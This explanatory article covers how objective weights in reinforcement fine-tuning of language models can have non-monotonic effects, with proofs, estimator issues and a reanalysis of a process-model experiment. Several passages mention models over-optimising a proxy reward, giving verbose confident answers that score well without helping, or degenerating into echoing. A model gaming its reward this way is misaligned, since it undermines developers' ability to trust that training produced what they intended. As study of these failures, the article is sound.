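# Non-monotonic responses to objective weights in reinforcement fine-tuning

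## What is an objective weight, and what counts as a non-monotonic response to it?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually a language model, by reinforcement learning on scores of the model's own outputs. The score is normally a sum of terms for different things the developer wants, such as a correct answer, the right format, harmless content and brevity. An objective weight, or coefficient, is the number that multiplies one of those terms. Developers expect a larger weight to produce more of whatever its term measures, and it often does. However, *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) found that extra weight on one dimension of quality failed to improve that dimension and could drive the model into a narrow, low-quality way of answering. A response to a weight is non-monotonic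 when the measured quantity rises over part of the range of weights and falls over another part.

### How training uses a score

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, to which the model writes outputs, often several per prompt. A scorer then rates each output. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides scorers into models trained on preference data, fixed rules (such as a check against the known answer) and language models acting as judges. The training algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the output scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the output's tokens more probable in future, a negative one makes them less probable, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes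 how this cycle repeats with new outputs, often for thousands of batches. The weight on a reward term affects the model only by changing these advantages.

Two algorithms dominate current practice, and the difference between them that matters for weights is the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict from each point in an output how much reward is still to come. The advantage compares the reward with that prediction, so it can vary from token to token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) saves memory by removing the second network. GRPO samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the differences from it are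 +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. GRPO usually divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, and every token in an answer then gets the same advantage.

### The objective

Written out, the quantity that training tries to maximise looks like this:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)+\alpha\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here x is a prompt, y an output from the model π_θ, r_k the score on the k-th measure and w_k the weight on that score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. H is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible outputs. The numbers w_k, β and α are objective weights.

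The reward terms describe the outputs that the developer wants. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the model moves away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the run. A larger β keeps the model closer to this starting point. The penalty is meant to limit the damage from imperfect scores. Lambert says that over-optimised models produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. Training on reward also tends to concentrate probability on a few ways of answering, so sampling turns up little that is new. The entropy bonus counters this by raising the objective when the distribution stays spread out.

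These weights interact. *SAGE* (2026) solves the objective exactly for a single reward, and the solution divides the reward by α + β. Raising either coefficient therefore weakens the reward's influence, and with several reward terms it would weaken the influence of them all.

Real configurations differ in which terms of the formula they use. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which describes a system that suggests follow-up edits to images, combines five reward terms with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Its weights on length and diversity rise during training when the suggestions miss a target and fall when they meet it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) sets the KL and entropy coefficients to zero and adds small penalties to the reward for a correct answer: 0.02 for logical contradiction or for reasoning that is only for show, and 0.05 for repetition or for reasoning that leaks into the reply. Lambert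 observes that many developers of reasoning models now turn off the KL penalty. Fixed weighted sums are still the usual way to combine rewards, according to Yang and colleagues.

The effective weight can also differ from the number in the configuration file. *Beyond Correctness* clips the total reward to between 0 and 1, so a repetition penalty can't further lower the score of an answer already at 0. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, describes a length penalty that applies only to successful outputs, and only on prompts where the share of successes passes a threshold. Raising that penalty's weight has no direct effect on outputs that don't meet both conditions.

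### The response curve and its shapes

A weight sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in one objective weight. A response curve plots the target quantity, which is what the developer wants the weighted term to raise or lower, against that weight. The target quantity needs to be measured separately from the total reward. For a penalty, it helps to flip the vertical axis so that higher points always mean more of the intended effect.

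Toxicologists' definition of a non-monotonic response to dose also works for objective weights. The European Food Safety Authority's *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* builds on a definition under which a curve is non-monotonic if its slope changes sign somewhere within the range of doses examined. A sweep of weights from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore cannot rule out a reversal at 0.5. The opinion also notes that the definition doesn't provide a way to decide from measured data whether a curve really reverses. With one training run per weight, an apparent reversal may only be variation between runs.

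It is not always possible to change only one weight. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), for example, defines the weights as fractions that sum to 1. Raising one weight therefore lowers at least one other, and the curve shows the combined effect of these changes.

Four shapes cover most of what sweeps show.

In *RefineSVG* (2026), the effect of an objective rises steadily with its weight. The paper trains a model to turn images into vector-graphics code, with an efficiency term that favours short code. At efficiency weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.33, the code was 373, 364, 347 and 344 tokens long, compared with 394 without the term. However, the weights sum to 1, and the other two terms clearly have some influence on length. Three runs with efficiency at 0.20 and different splits of the remainder gave 357, 364 and 367 tokens, a spread as large as the change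 from 0.10 to 0.20. The overall trend is therefore much more believable than the individual steps.

On a **plateau**, increasing the weight neither improves nor harms the measured outcome. *Beyond Variance* (2026) varied a coefficient that sets how heavily wrong answers count and measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@k was lowest at a coefficient of 1, generally higher at larger values, and almost flat from about 50 upwards.

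Performance can rise and then fall as an objective's weight increases. *OASES* (2026) trains models that search for information, and rewards intermediate steps that bring the model nearer to the right answer. The paper plots F1, a measure of overlap between the final answer and the reference answer, against the weight on those step rewards. F1 peaked at a weight of 0.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and at 0.2 for one with 14 billion. Every positive weight still gave a higher F1 than a weight of zero, so the decline after the peak is not a reason to remove the step rewards.

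In a **sudden collapse**, the model changes little until the weight reaches some value, then converges on one narrow, degenerate behaviour. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training from unverified real-world feedback, reports a collapse caused by combining penalties for echoing, repetition, low diversity and empty replies. Positive rewards typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, and the combined penalties overwhelmed them. The model began echoing the prompt, later the system prompt, and eventually any familiar text. Cutting the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent fixed the problem. The anti-echo penalty seems to have caused the behaviour it was meant to prevent, but the example cannot establish this, because the penalties acted together and nobody varied the anti-echo weight alone.

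Abrupt changes can also be increases. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an entropy coefficient of 0.001 caused no problems, but at 0.005 the model's entropy exploded by step 40 of training. The larger weight did increase entropy, but by far more than intended. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy at its maximum gives a uniform distribution over tokens, so the output is noise.

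A single sweep over a weight can produce differently shaped responses in different quantities, so anyone who calls a response non-monotonic has to name the quantity. When *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) lowered the coefficient of a length penalty, answers grew longer smoothly, while task performance improved at first and then levelled off.

### Reversal, trade-off and collapse

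A hypothetical example distinguishes three outcomes that are easy to confuse. A developer adds a brevity term to the training objective of two question-answering models and trains each model with four different weights on that term.

| Weight on brevity | Model A: words per answer | Model A: accuracy | Model B: words per answer | Model B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 80% | 300 | 80% |
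| 0.1 | 240 | 79% | 240 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 180 | 74% | 270 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 61% | 330 | 78% |

Model A shows a trade-off. As the weight on brevity increases down the table, answers get shorter and accuracy falls. The developer may dislike the loss of accuracy, but increasing the weight has the intended effect on brevity. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) reports a real case from image generation. Raising the weight on PickScore, an automated rating of how much people would like an image, from 1 to 4, 7 and 10 improved PickScore but consistently lowered the model's scores on its other two rewards, for legible text and for colour.

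Model B shows a reversal because its answers get longer as the weight on brevity rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This would count as a reversal even if accuracy had gone up. A developer who compared only 0 and 0.2 would miss it and report that the brevity term works, since answers at 0.2 are still shorter than with no brevity term. The run at 0.1 reveals the reversal because its answers are shorter than those at 0.2.

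Now suppose the developer trains Model A with a weight of 0.8 and it replies "Unsure." to every question. This is a collapse because accuracy is zero, even though the one-word answers are the model's best result on brevity. A collapse can occur with or without a reversal, and it may not show up at all in a plot of the target quantity alone.

### Three quantities under one name

"Answers got longer" still leaves open which answers, and whether length was the point.

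The *training value* of a term is its average, before multiplication by the weight, on the outputs that the model samples during training. The weighted figure is no use for comparing runs in a sweep, because doubling the weight doubles it even when the outputs stay the same. The *held-out value* is the same unweighted average on prompts that the model did not train on. The *wider property* is what the measure stands for. For a word count, that might be concision, meaning that the output gives the reader everything necessary and no padding. A model can cut its word count without becoming concise in this sense if it leaves out the steps of an argument.

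Reports often give one of these figures and discuss another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports training and held-out values separately. It trains models for clinical counselling and creative writing with penalties on specific bad habits, including one it labels "circular pseudo-profound dialogue". For each habit, it gives the percentage of training outputs that show it at each step and, for held-out prompts, a rate averaged over four judge passes, with error bars. Neither figure alone establishes whether the wider property, the quality of the counselling or fiction, improved.

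Lambert draws a similar distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation. In overfitting, the measure improves on training data but gets worse on held-out data. In over-optimisation, the model improves on the measure even on new prompts, while what the developer cared about declines, because the measure is only a proxy for it. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than before. Over-optimisation is usually drawn as a curve that rises and then falls, with training time or distance from the reference model on the horizontal axis. Showing a non-monotonic response to a weight requires several runs at different weights, compared at a point in training that does not itself favour one of them, so a peak in quality partway through a single run is not enough.

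Reported cases are best classified by which of these quantities fell. If the training value fell as its own weight rose, something went wrong in the optimisation, and the developer's assumption about weights failed. If only the held-out value fell, the model learned the behaviour on its training prompts but did not carry it over to others. If only the wider property fell, the assumption still holds, since more weight did bring more of what the term measures, and the problem is the choice of measure or what the term displaced. The bend in *OASES* is a fall in the wider property, here the quality of final answers. The F1 curve does not show whether the step rewards themselves kept rising with their weight.

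## Why should more weight bring more of the quantity, and when does that reasoning fail?

A short proof shows that if training finds the best possible model for its objective at every weight, then raising the weight on one term and changing nothing else cannot lower that term. Real runs rarely find the best possible model, but the proof still helps narrow down the possible causes when a term falls.

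### The proof

Write the objective as f(π) + w·g(π). Here π is a policy, meaning the probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs. The function g is the average score on the term whose weight w the developer varies, and f is everything else: the other rewards and any KL penalty or entropy bonus, all with fixed weights. Suppose that π₁ is the best policy at weight w₁, and π₂ is the best at a larger weight w₂. Neither can beat the other at the other's own weight, so

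$$f(\pi_1)+w_1\,g(\pi_1)\;\ge\;f(\pi_2)+w_1\,g(\pi_2)$$

$$f(\pi_2)+w_2\,g(\pi_2)\;\ge\;f(\pi_1)+w_2\,g(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every f, and the rest rearranges to

$$(w_2-w_1)\,\big(g(\pi_2)-g(\pi_1)\big)\;\ge\;0$$

Since w₂ − w₁ is positive, g(π₂) is at least as large as g(π₁).

This is a standard result in optimisation. In their lecture notes *Penalty Methods*, Venkatraman and Lakshmanan (2013) prove for minimisation that as the coefficient on a penalty rises, the penalty at the minimum cannot rise. They also prove that the rest of the objective cannot improve. In the notation used here, f(π₂) is no larger than f(π₁), provided w₁ is not negative.

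Raising a weight therefore normally produces a trade-off, and a fall in f is not a sign of a fault. The proof also doesn't limit how far f can fall. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with conciseness as the only reward, which is the limiting case of increasing the weight on conciseness. The model's replies averaged two tokens, and none was correct.

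The proof does not require f and g to be smooth, or π to range over every possible policy. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* points out that multipliers work for any real-valued objective "over any set whatever", whereas *Linear and Nonlinear Programming* deals mostly with well-behaved functions. The set can therefore be the policies that one neural network can represent. The weighted term can also be the KL penalty or the entropy bonus, so at the exact optimum, a larger β cannot increase the divergence from the reference model, and a larger α cannot reduce entropy.

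However, f and g must be the same functions in both runs. Lu and Jiang's conciseness reward does not meet this condition, because it gives 1 to a response shorter than the average of all outputs so far in that run, and 0 otherwise. The threshold therefore depends on the run and changes during it, so a conciseness score of 0.9 in one run may mean much longer answers than 0.9 in another.

Economists call a more general version of this argument monotone comparative statics. The University of Wisconsin lecture notes *Monotone Compar. Statics* define an objective as having "increasing differences" if the advantage of a higher choice over a lower one never shrinks as some parameter rises. A weighted term has this property when policies are ranked by g, because each increase in w adds most to the policies with the most g. The notes compare whole sets of best choices because several may tie, in which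 case two perfect runs at the same weight could end with different values of g. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) connects abrupt changes in behaviour with near-ties, where a small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one way of answering to another that is almost equally good. The proof therefore allows g to rise steadily, stay flat or jump upwards as w increases, but not to fall.

In the earlier hypothetical, for example, raising Model B's brevity weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made its answers longer and slightly less accurate. If accuracy and brevity were the only terms in the objective, the model trained at 0.2 would score higher than the model trained at 0.4, even when both were scored with the brevity weight at 0.4. Training at 0.4 therefore did not produce the best available model for that objective.

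### How large the response should be

A KL penalty makes it possible to calculate the response exactly. Let f and g now be the scores of a single output y, and let the objective be the average of f + w·g minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of the known result that the unique best policy is the reference model reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

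$$\pi_w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big((f(y)+w\,g(y))/\beta\big)}{Z(w)}$$

Z(w) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first derivative of log Z(w) with respect to w is the mean of g divided by β, and the second derivative is the variance of g divided by β². It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(g)}{\beta}\;\ge\;0$$

A variance is never negative, so the mean of g never falls as its weight rises. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this relation between mean and variance "the usual exponential-family identity". In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it to prove a related result, that multiplying the whole reward by a larger number never brings the best policy closer to the reference.

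The formula explains why responses level off. If a term is either 1 or 0, such as a format check, raising its weight by Δ multiplies the odds of passing by exp(Δ/β), whatever the other rewards are. With β at 0.1, an extra 0.1 of weight multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This raises a pass rate of 50% to 73%, but a pass rate of 99% only to 99.6%, because the score hardly varies by then. With β at 0.01, the same extra weight would raise 50% to above 99.99%, which would look like a jump in most sweeps.

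For any other quantity h whose own weight stays fixed, a covariance replaces the variance, and the mean of h changes at the rate Cov(g, h)/β. It falls if outputs that score well on g tend to score badly on h. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives an exact version for large changes, in which the gain in a quantity equals the covariance, under the starting model, between that quantity and the factor by which each output's probability changes. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the formula with h as the true quality that g is supposed to measure.

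Lu and Jiang derive a similar law for a single small training step. A reward rises or falls according to its covariance with the total score. For a weighted sum, this covariance splits into one part for each term, and a reward's own part is its weight times its variance. Raising the weight increases this part, which is never negative, but the other parts can still make the covariance negative, so a reward with a positive weight can fall *during* a run. With a smaller weight, the same step would have lowered the reward further, so this fall is not a reversal in the sense used here.

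The law predicts whole runs less well, which Lu and Jiang attribute to its covering only one step at a time. In one of their experiments, on instruction following, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of training prompts and ended about 0.04 below its starting value. In another, on mathematics, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 although its covariance with the total was almost never negative.

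The same paper includes a rough check of the basic prediction. Its COVER method raises the weight on a reward during training whenever a version of that covariance is below a chosen target, and higher targets put more weight on accuracy. When accuracy ended with 33%, 46%, 61% and 74% of the total weight, final accuracy was 0.358, 0.389, 0.383 and 0.435. The one dip, 0.006, is far smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The weights changed during training, so this was not a proper weight sweep, but the overall pattern matches the proof's prediction.

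### When the weights must add up to one

So far, raising one weight has left the others alone. That is impossible when the weights are shares of a fixed total, a convention that *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) builds into its definition of a weighted sum of rewards. With two terms the reward is w·g + (1 − w)·h, and the derivative at the exact optimum becomes

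$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}(g)-\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(g,h)}{\beta}$$

This is negative whenever the covariance exceeds the variance. So g falls if outputs that score one point higher on g tend to score more than one point higher on h. With more than two terms, the formula still holds if the other weights all shrink by the same factor and h is the weighted average of the other terms.

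The effect appears even in a model with only two possible outputs, A and B. Both are equally likely under the reference model, and β is 0.5. A scores 0.1 on g and 1 on h, and B scores 0 on both.

| | Weight on g | Weight on h | Total score of A | Probability of A | Mean of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.838 | 0.084 |
| Weights sum to one | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.636 | 0.064 |
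| Weight on h unchanged | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.853 | 0.085 |

Quadrupling the weight on g lowers the mean of g by about a quarter if the extra weight is taken from h. If the weight on h stays fixed, the mean of g rises slightly, as expected. Output A scores higher than output B on both measures, but nearly all of its advantage comes from h. Moving weight from h to g therefore removes most of A's reward advantage, and the KL penalty pulls the model back towards choosing A and B equally often.

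This result depends on the KL penalty. Without it, A would be the best output at either setting, and the mean of g would stay at 0.1. More generally, without the penalty, dividing the reward by 1 − w gives h plus w/(1 − w) times g. The single weight on g rises with w, so the original proof applies. With the penalty, the division also changes the KL coefficient to β/(1 − w), which rises from 0.625 to 2.5 in the example. In effect, raising w increases both the weight on g and the weight on staying close to the reference.

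Even without a KL penalty, a run of fixed length with weights that sum to one can show the same reversal, because stopping a run early has a similar effect to the penalty. In the idealised update that Lu and Jiang analyse, each step multiplies an output's probability by the exponential of η times its total score, where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities. After k steps, the policy is exactly the one that would be optimal under a KL penalty with β equal to 1/(kη) and the starting model as the reference.

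The exception may matter for the process-model experiment by Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, whose weights sum to one.

### Assumptions that real runs break

Even with independent weights, the step from the proof to a real training run relies on six assumptions.

- The proof compares the best policies for two weights, whereas gradient-based training can settle on a policy that is better only than its close neighbours.
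- Training can reinforce only what the model samples, so extra weight on a behaviour that never appears has no direct effect.
- The updates have to follow the stated objective on average, and some common ways of estimating a term do not.
- One network answers every prompt, so an update meant for one kind of prompt can change the answers to another, as when a model rewarded for abstaining on hard questions also abstains on easy ones.
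- The term may not measure what the developer meant it to measure, so that its score rises while the real quality falls.
- Changing a weight may also change the effective step size, for instance because the algorithm divides by the spread of the total reward.

Failures of optimisation and exploration often occur together. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates both on a small problem with two reward peaks, at 1.0 and 0.6. The policy began near the lower peak, as a pretrained model may initially strongly favour a decent but second-rate way of answering. Standard training quickly converged to 0.6 and stayed there. If two runs with different weights settle on different peaks, the proof does not guarantee that the run with the larger weight has more g.

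The problem is worse when good outputs are rare. Lu and Jiang derive a condition that guarantees training keeps progressing towards the optimum, and it becomes harder to satisfy as the model gives the best output less probability. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) finds that, in a case with three possible outcomes, standard methods can get trapped when one undesirable outcome has almost all the probability. It also cites earlier work showing that the gradient becomes small when the model's outputs earn nearly equal rewards. In such cases, a larger weight scales up a very small difference between the sampled outputs.

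A training run can end with a worse policy than it had earlier, even when it has only one objective. When Lu and Jiang trained a model on accuracy alone, its accuracy on test problems ended about 0.06 below its peak.

The assumption about estimators concerns code that developers seldom look at. There are too many possible outputs to sum the KL divergence over all of them, so training estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) study two estimators in *A Comedy of Estimators*. K1 is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for a token to the reference model's probability. K3 uses the inverse ratio r in the expression r − 1 − log r, which is less noisy. Both give the right divergence on average. But training needs the right *gradient*, the direction in which to change the model, and whether it gets that depends on where the code puts the estimate.

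If the code subtracts K1 from the reward, the gradient is correct on average, provided that the samples come from the current model. If the code puts K1 directly into the loss, the software differentiates each sample's estimate but does not account for how changing the model changes which outputs it samples. The resulting gradient term averages to exactly zero, so β only scales noise, and no value of β pulls the model towards the reference. Shah and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and training was unstable at all of them except 0.1. Subtracting K3 from the reward was worse, and both models they tested collapsed partly or completely at every value.

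Training with K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, was stable, but the gradient does not match the stated penalty either. It corresponds to a different divergence, calculated token by token with the roles of the two models swapped. A developer who raises β in this setup therefore puts more weight on something other than the quantity in the written objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends putting the KL term in the reward for now and reporting which estimator a run used and where it was applied. It adds that the same recipe gives different numbers in TRL, veRL and Open-R1 because these training libraries aggregate the loss differently by default.

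Unlike the other assumptions, those about shared networks and faulty measures are not needed for the proof. A shared network limits which policies are possible, but the proof holds for any set of policies, so g still cannot fall on average over the training prompts, though it can fall on some of them. The proof also holds for a faulty measure because it concerns only the score. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe a learned reward that ranks a worthless option first because of one misleading comparison, and a perfect optimiser would choose that option.

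A true reversal in the optimised term, beyond the variation between repeated runs, therefore always points to coupled weights or to a broken assumption about optimisation, exploration, estimation or step size. Scoring both trained models under both complete objectives, including any KL or entropy term, helps distinguish these causes. With coupled weights and perfect training, each model scores at least as well as the other on the objective it was trained for. With independent weights, a reversal means at least one model scores worse than the other on the objective it was trained for, and that model's run is the one to investigate.

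## Can emphasising one quality in a multi-part reward lower that quality?

In one set of runs, Rombach and colleagues raised the weight on one of three quality scores from a third to three fifths, and a Llama model scored lower on whichever quality they had emphasised. This is the clearest reported case, and the paper's other runs can be used to check how much of the fall is due to the weights.

### The process-model experiment

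The task is to turn a written description of a business procedure into a diagram in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard way of drawing the tasks, decisions and messages in a process. The language model writes the diagram as structured text and a program converts it. An output is valid if the conversion works and the diagram has at least two elements. Software then gives each valid diagram three scores between 0 and 1:

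- Syntactic quality is the average of 16 checks on the rules of the notation, for instance that every branching point has a matching point where the branches rejoin.
- Pragmatic quality is the average of 15 measures of how easily a person could follow the diagram. Small, simple diagrams generally score well.
- Semantic quality is the average of seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram of the same procedure.

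The reward for a valid output is a weighted sum of the three scores. An invalid output normally gets −1. With equal weights, each score has a weight of one third. In runs that emphasise one score, that score has a weight of three fifths and the other two have a weight of one fifth each.

Rombach and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO that adjusts the probability of a whole output instead of each token. The model wrote four outputs for each of 1,552 training descriptions, and the algorithm turned their rewards into advantages as GRPO does. Some runs started from a model that had already learned to imitate reference diagrams through supervised fine-tuning, and others from the ordinary instruction-following model. The test set had 105 new descriptions, and the model wrote one output for each.

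The researchers also implemented the equal-weight reward in two separate software pipelines and trained every starting model with both. For each quality, the table compares these two runs with the run that emphasised it. All scores are averages over valid outputs.

| Starting model | Emphasised quality | Its score with equal weights (two runs) | Its score when emphasised | Valid outputs with equal weights | Valid outputs when emphasised |
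|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | Syntactic | 0.926, 0.869 | 0.662 | 102, 101 | 82 |
| | Pragmatic | 0.934, 0.923 | 0.813 | 102, 101 | 82 |
| | Semantic | 0.594, 0.592 | 0.564 | 102, 101 | 38 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | Syntactic | 0.888, 0.876 | 0.881 | 101, 101 | 99 |
| | Pragmatic | 0.923, 0.922 | 0.946 | 101, 101 | 102 |
| | Semantic | 0.567, 0.584 | 0.548 | 101, 101 | 92 |
| Llama, not fine-tuned | Syntactic | 0.664, 0.839 | 0.769 | 88, 39 | 26 |
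| | Pragmatic | 0.885, 0.937 | 0.929 | 88, 39 | 83 |
| | Semantic | 0.546, 0.577 | 0.588 | 88, 39 | 93 |
| Qwen, not fine-tuned | Syntactic | 0.875, 0.895 | 0.898 | 94, 87 | 90 |
| | Pragmatic | 0.920, 0.904 | 0.938 | 94, 87 | 88 |
| | Semantic | 0.601, 0.609 | 0.594 | 94, 87 | 96 |

In the first three rows, Llama's score fell on whichever quality was emphasised. Emphasising syntax lowered its syntactic score from 0.926 to 0.662 and the number of valid outputs from 102 to 82. This is not a trade-off, because the held-out score for the emphasised quality itself fell. No emphasised Llama run beat the first equal-weight run on any of the three scores.

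However, the three runs failed in different ways. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model produced 36 valid outputs and scored 0.824 on syntax, 0.794 on pragmatic quality and 0.561 on semantic quality. The run that emphasised semantic quality barely improved on this, with 38 valid outputs and a semantic score of 0.564. The run that emphasised pragmatic quality learned to produce valid diagrams, but its pragmatic score rose by only 0.019.

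Only the syntax run ended below its starting point on the quality it emphasised. Its syntactic scores collapsed into a tight cluster around 0.662, whatever the description. It still became better at producing valid diagrams. With invalid outputs counted as zero, its average syntactic score rose from 0.28 to 0.52 during training, compared with 0.90 for the first equal-weight run.

### Qwen, and the runs without supervised fine-tuning

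Qwen's results after supervised fine-tuning are mixed. Emphasising syntax made no clear difference. Emphasising pragmatic quality raised it from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered syntactic quality from 0.888 to 0.812, an ordinary trade-off. Emphasising semantic quality lowered it slightly and raised pragmatic quality to 0.962, higher than in the run that emphasised pragmatic quality.

Rombach and colleagues suggest that pragmatic quality is the easiest of the three to improve, because a model can always draw a simpler diagram. Learning the rules of the notation is harder, and semantic quality depends on a reference diagram that the model is never given. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, similarly reports that a model often maximises the easier objective at the expense of the harder one, even when both have equal weights.

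The pattern changes again without supervised fine-tuning. Llama's semantic score was higher when that quality was emphasised than in either equal-weight run, and the same was true of Qwen's syntactic and pragmatic scores. The highest syntactic score in the experiment, 0.928, came from a Qwen run that emphasised semantic quality.

In the twelve comparisons, the emphasised score was below both equal-weight runs five times, above both four times and between them three times. The paper's summary, that emphasising a dimension fails to improve it, is therefore too strong, because it fits mainly the results for Llama after supervised fine-tuning.

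### Why might emphasis have failed?

Rombach and colleagues argue that unequal weights reduce the information in the reward. Training compares four outputs to the same prompt, and a score with three fifths of the weight dominates that comparison. After supervised fine-tuning, a model may write four outputs that are nearly equal on that score. The advantages then become noisy, and the model drifts instead of improving. The researchers add that all three scores describe the same diagram, so changes that improve one score can damage the structure the others depend on.

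The argument about information has a gap, because near-ties on syntax don't by themselves explain why syntax got worse. If four valid outputs have exactly the same syntactic score, subtracting the group's average removes the syntax term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between weighting the other two scores at a fifth each and at a third each. Both reward settings then produce identical advantages. Emphasis can change the update only when syntax varies, and then it gives more credit to the outputs with better syntax. Group normalisation can still lose information in other ways.

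Another possible explanation is that the weights sum to one, so emphasising one term takes weight away from the others. As the previous section explained, taking weight away from correlated terms can lower the emphasised term even when training works perfectly, if a KL penalty or a limited number of steps holds the model near its starting point. Scoring the model trained to emphasise syntax and the first equal-weight model on the syntax-emphasising reward provides a check. Using the published averages and counting −1 for each invalid output, the syntax model scores 0.32 and the equal-weight model scores 0.81. The gap is similar for the reward that emphasises pragmatic quality (0.39 against 0.81) and larger for the one that emphasises semantic quality (−0.40 against 0.68).

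In all three cases, then, emphasising a reward produced a model far less suited to it than the same starting model and amount of training could have produced. The coupled weights may have contributed, since we can't tell from the averages how far each model moved from its starting point. But gaps this large suggest that the optimisation itself went wrong.

### How much could be chance?

Each setting was trained only once. The paper reports significance tests, and most of Llama's losses have very small p-values. The tests take the difference between two trained models on each test description, randomly flip the signs of these differences many times, and count how often the average is as large as the real one. This is a reasonable way to check whether one trained model would also beat the other on new descriptions, but it cannot establish whether training again with the same reward weights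 would give the same result.

The duplicate pipelines show that a difference between two runs can be highly significant even when the weights haven't changed. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.926 on syntax with one pipeline and 0.869 with the other, although the reward was mathematically the same. The test gives an adjusted p-value below 0.00002 for this difference of 0.057. Without supervised fine-tuning, the gap is 0.175, and the number of valid outputs is 88 in one run and 39 in the other. Rombach and colleagues treat the differences between the pipelines cautiously, and list training randomness and implementation details among the possible causes.

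These gaps are a rough guide to which falls to take seriously:

- Qwen's semantic score fell by 0.019 after supervised fine-tuning, but its two equal-weight runs differ by 0.017 on the same score. This is no evidence of a reversal.
- Llama's semantic score fell by 0.030. Its duplicates differ by only 0.002 after supervised fine-tuning but by 0.031 without it, so this fall is weak evidence too.
- Llama's pragmatic score fell by 0.121, well above the duplicate gaps of 0.011 and 0.052.
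- Llama's syntactic score fell by 0.264 from the first equal-weight run and by 0.207 from the second. Both figures are larger than either duplicate gap, though 0.207 is not much larger than 0.175.

One of the equal-weight Llama runs without supervised fine-tuning ended in almost the same state as the collapsed run that emphasised syntax. It scored 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546 on the three qualities, against 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551 for the collapsed run. Llama can evidently fall into this narrow way of answering without any emphasis on syntax. Rombach and colleagues suggest that both runs got stuck because training cannot escape once all four outputs in a group are similarly poor. If so, the weights may only have changed the chance of getting stuck, which a single run can't measure.

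Qwen also collapsed with equal weights. When the researchers replaced the −1 penalty for invalid outputs with 0, fine-tuned Qwen began to apply one simple template to every description. It passed about 12 of the 16 syntax checks each time and scored 0.964 on pragmatic quality. It produced 104 valid outputs without the penalty and 101 with it, so the penalty's main effect was not on validity. The researchers think the penalty kept the diagrams varied. Removing it also lowered syntactic quality and raised pragmatic quality in Qwen without supervised fine-tuning, so this finding is a little more secure than one based on a single pair of runs.

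Scoring only valid outputs also makes the effect of emphasis harder to judge. Without supervised fine-tuning, Llama's syntactic score with emphasis is 0.769, which lies between the scores of the two duplicate equal-weight runs, so whether emphasis helped depends on which duplicate is the baseline. However, the 0.769 is based on only 26 valid outputs. If invalid outputs count as zero, the emphasised run scores 0.19, below both equal-weight runs (0.56 and 0.31), and the ranking of those two runs reverses. The significance tests also leave out invalid outputs, since they use only the descriptions for which both models produced a valid diagram, at most 38 of the 105 for Llama's semantic run.

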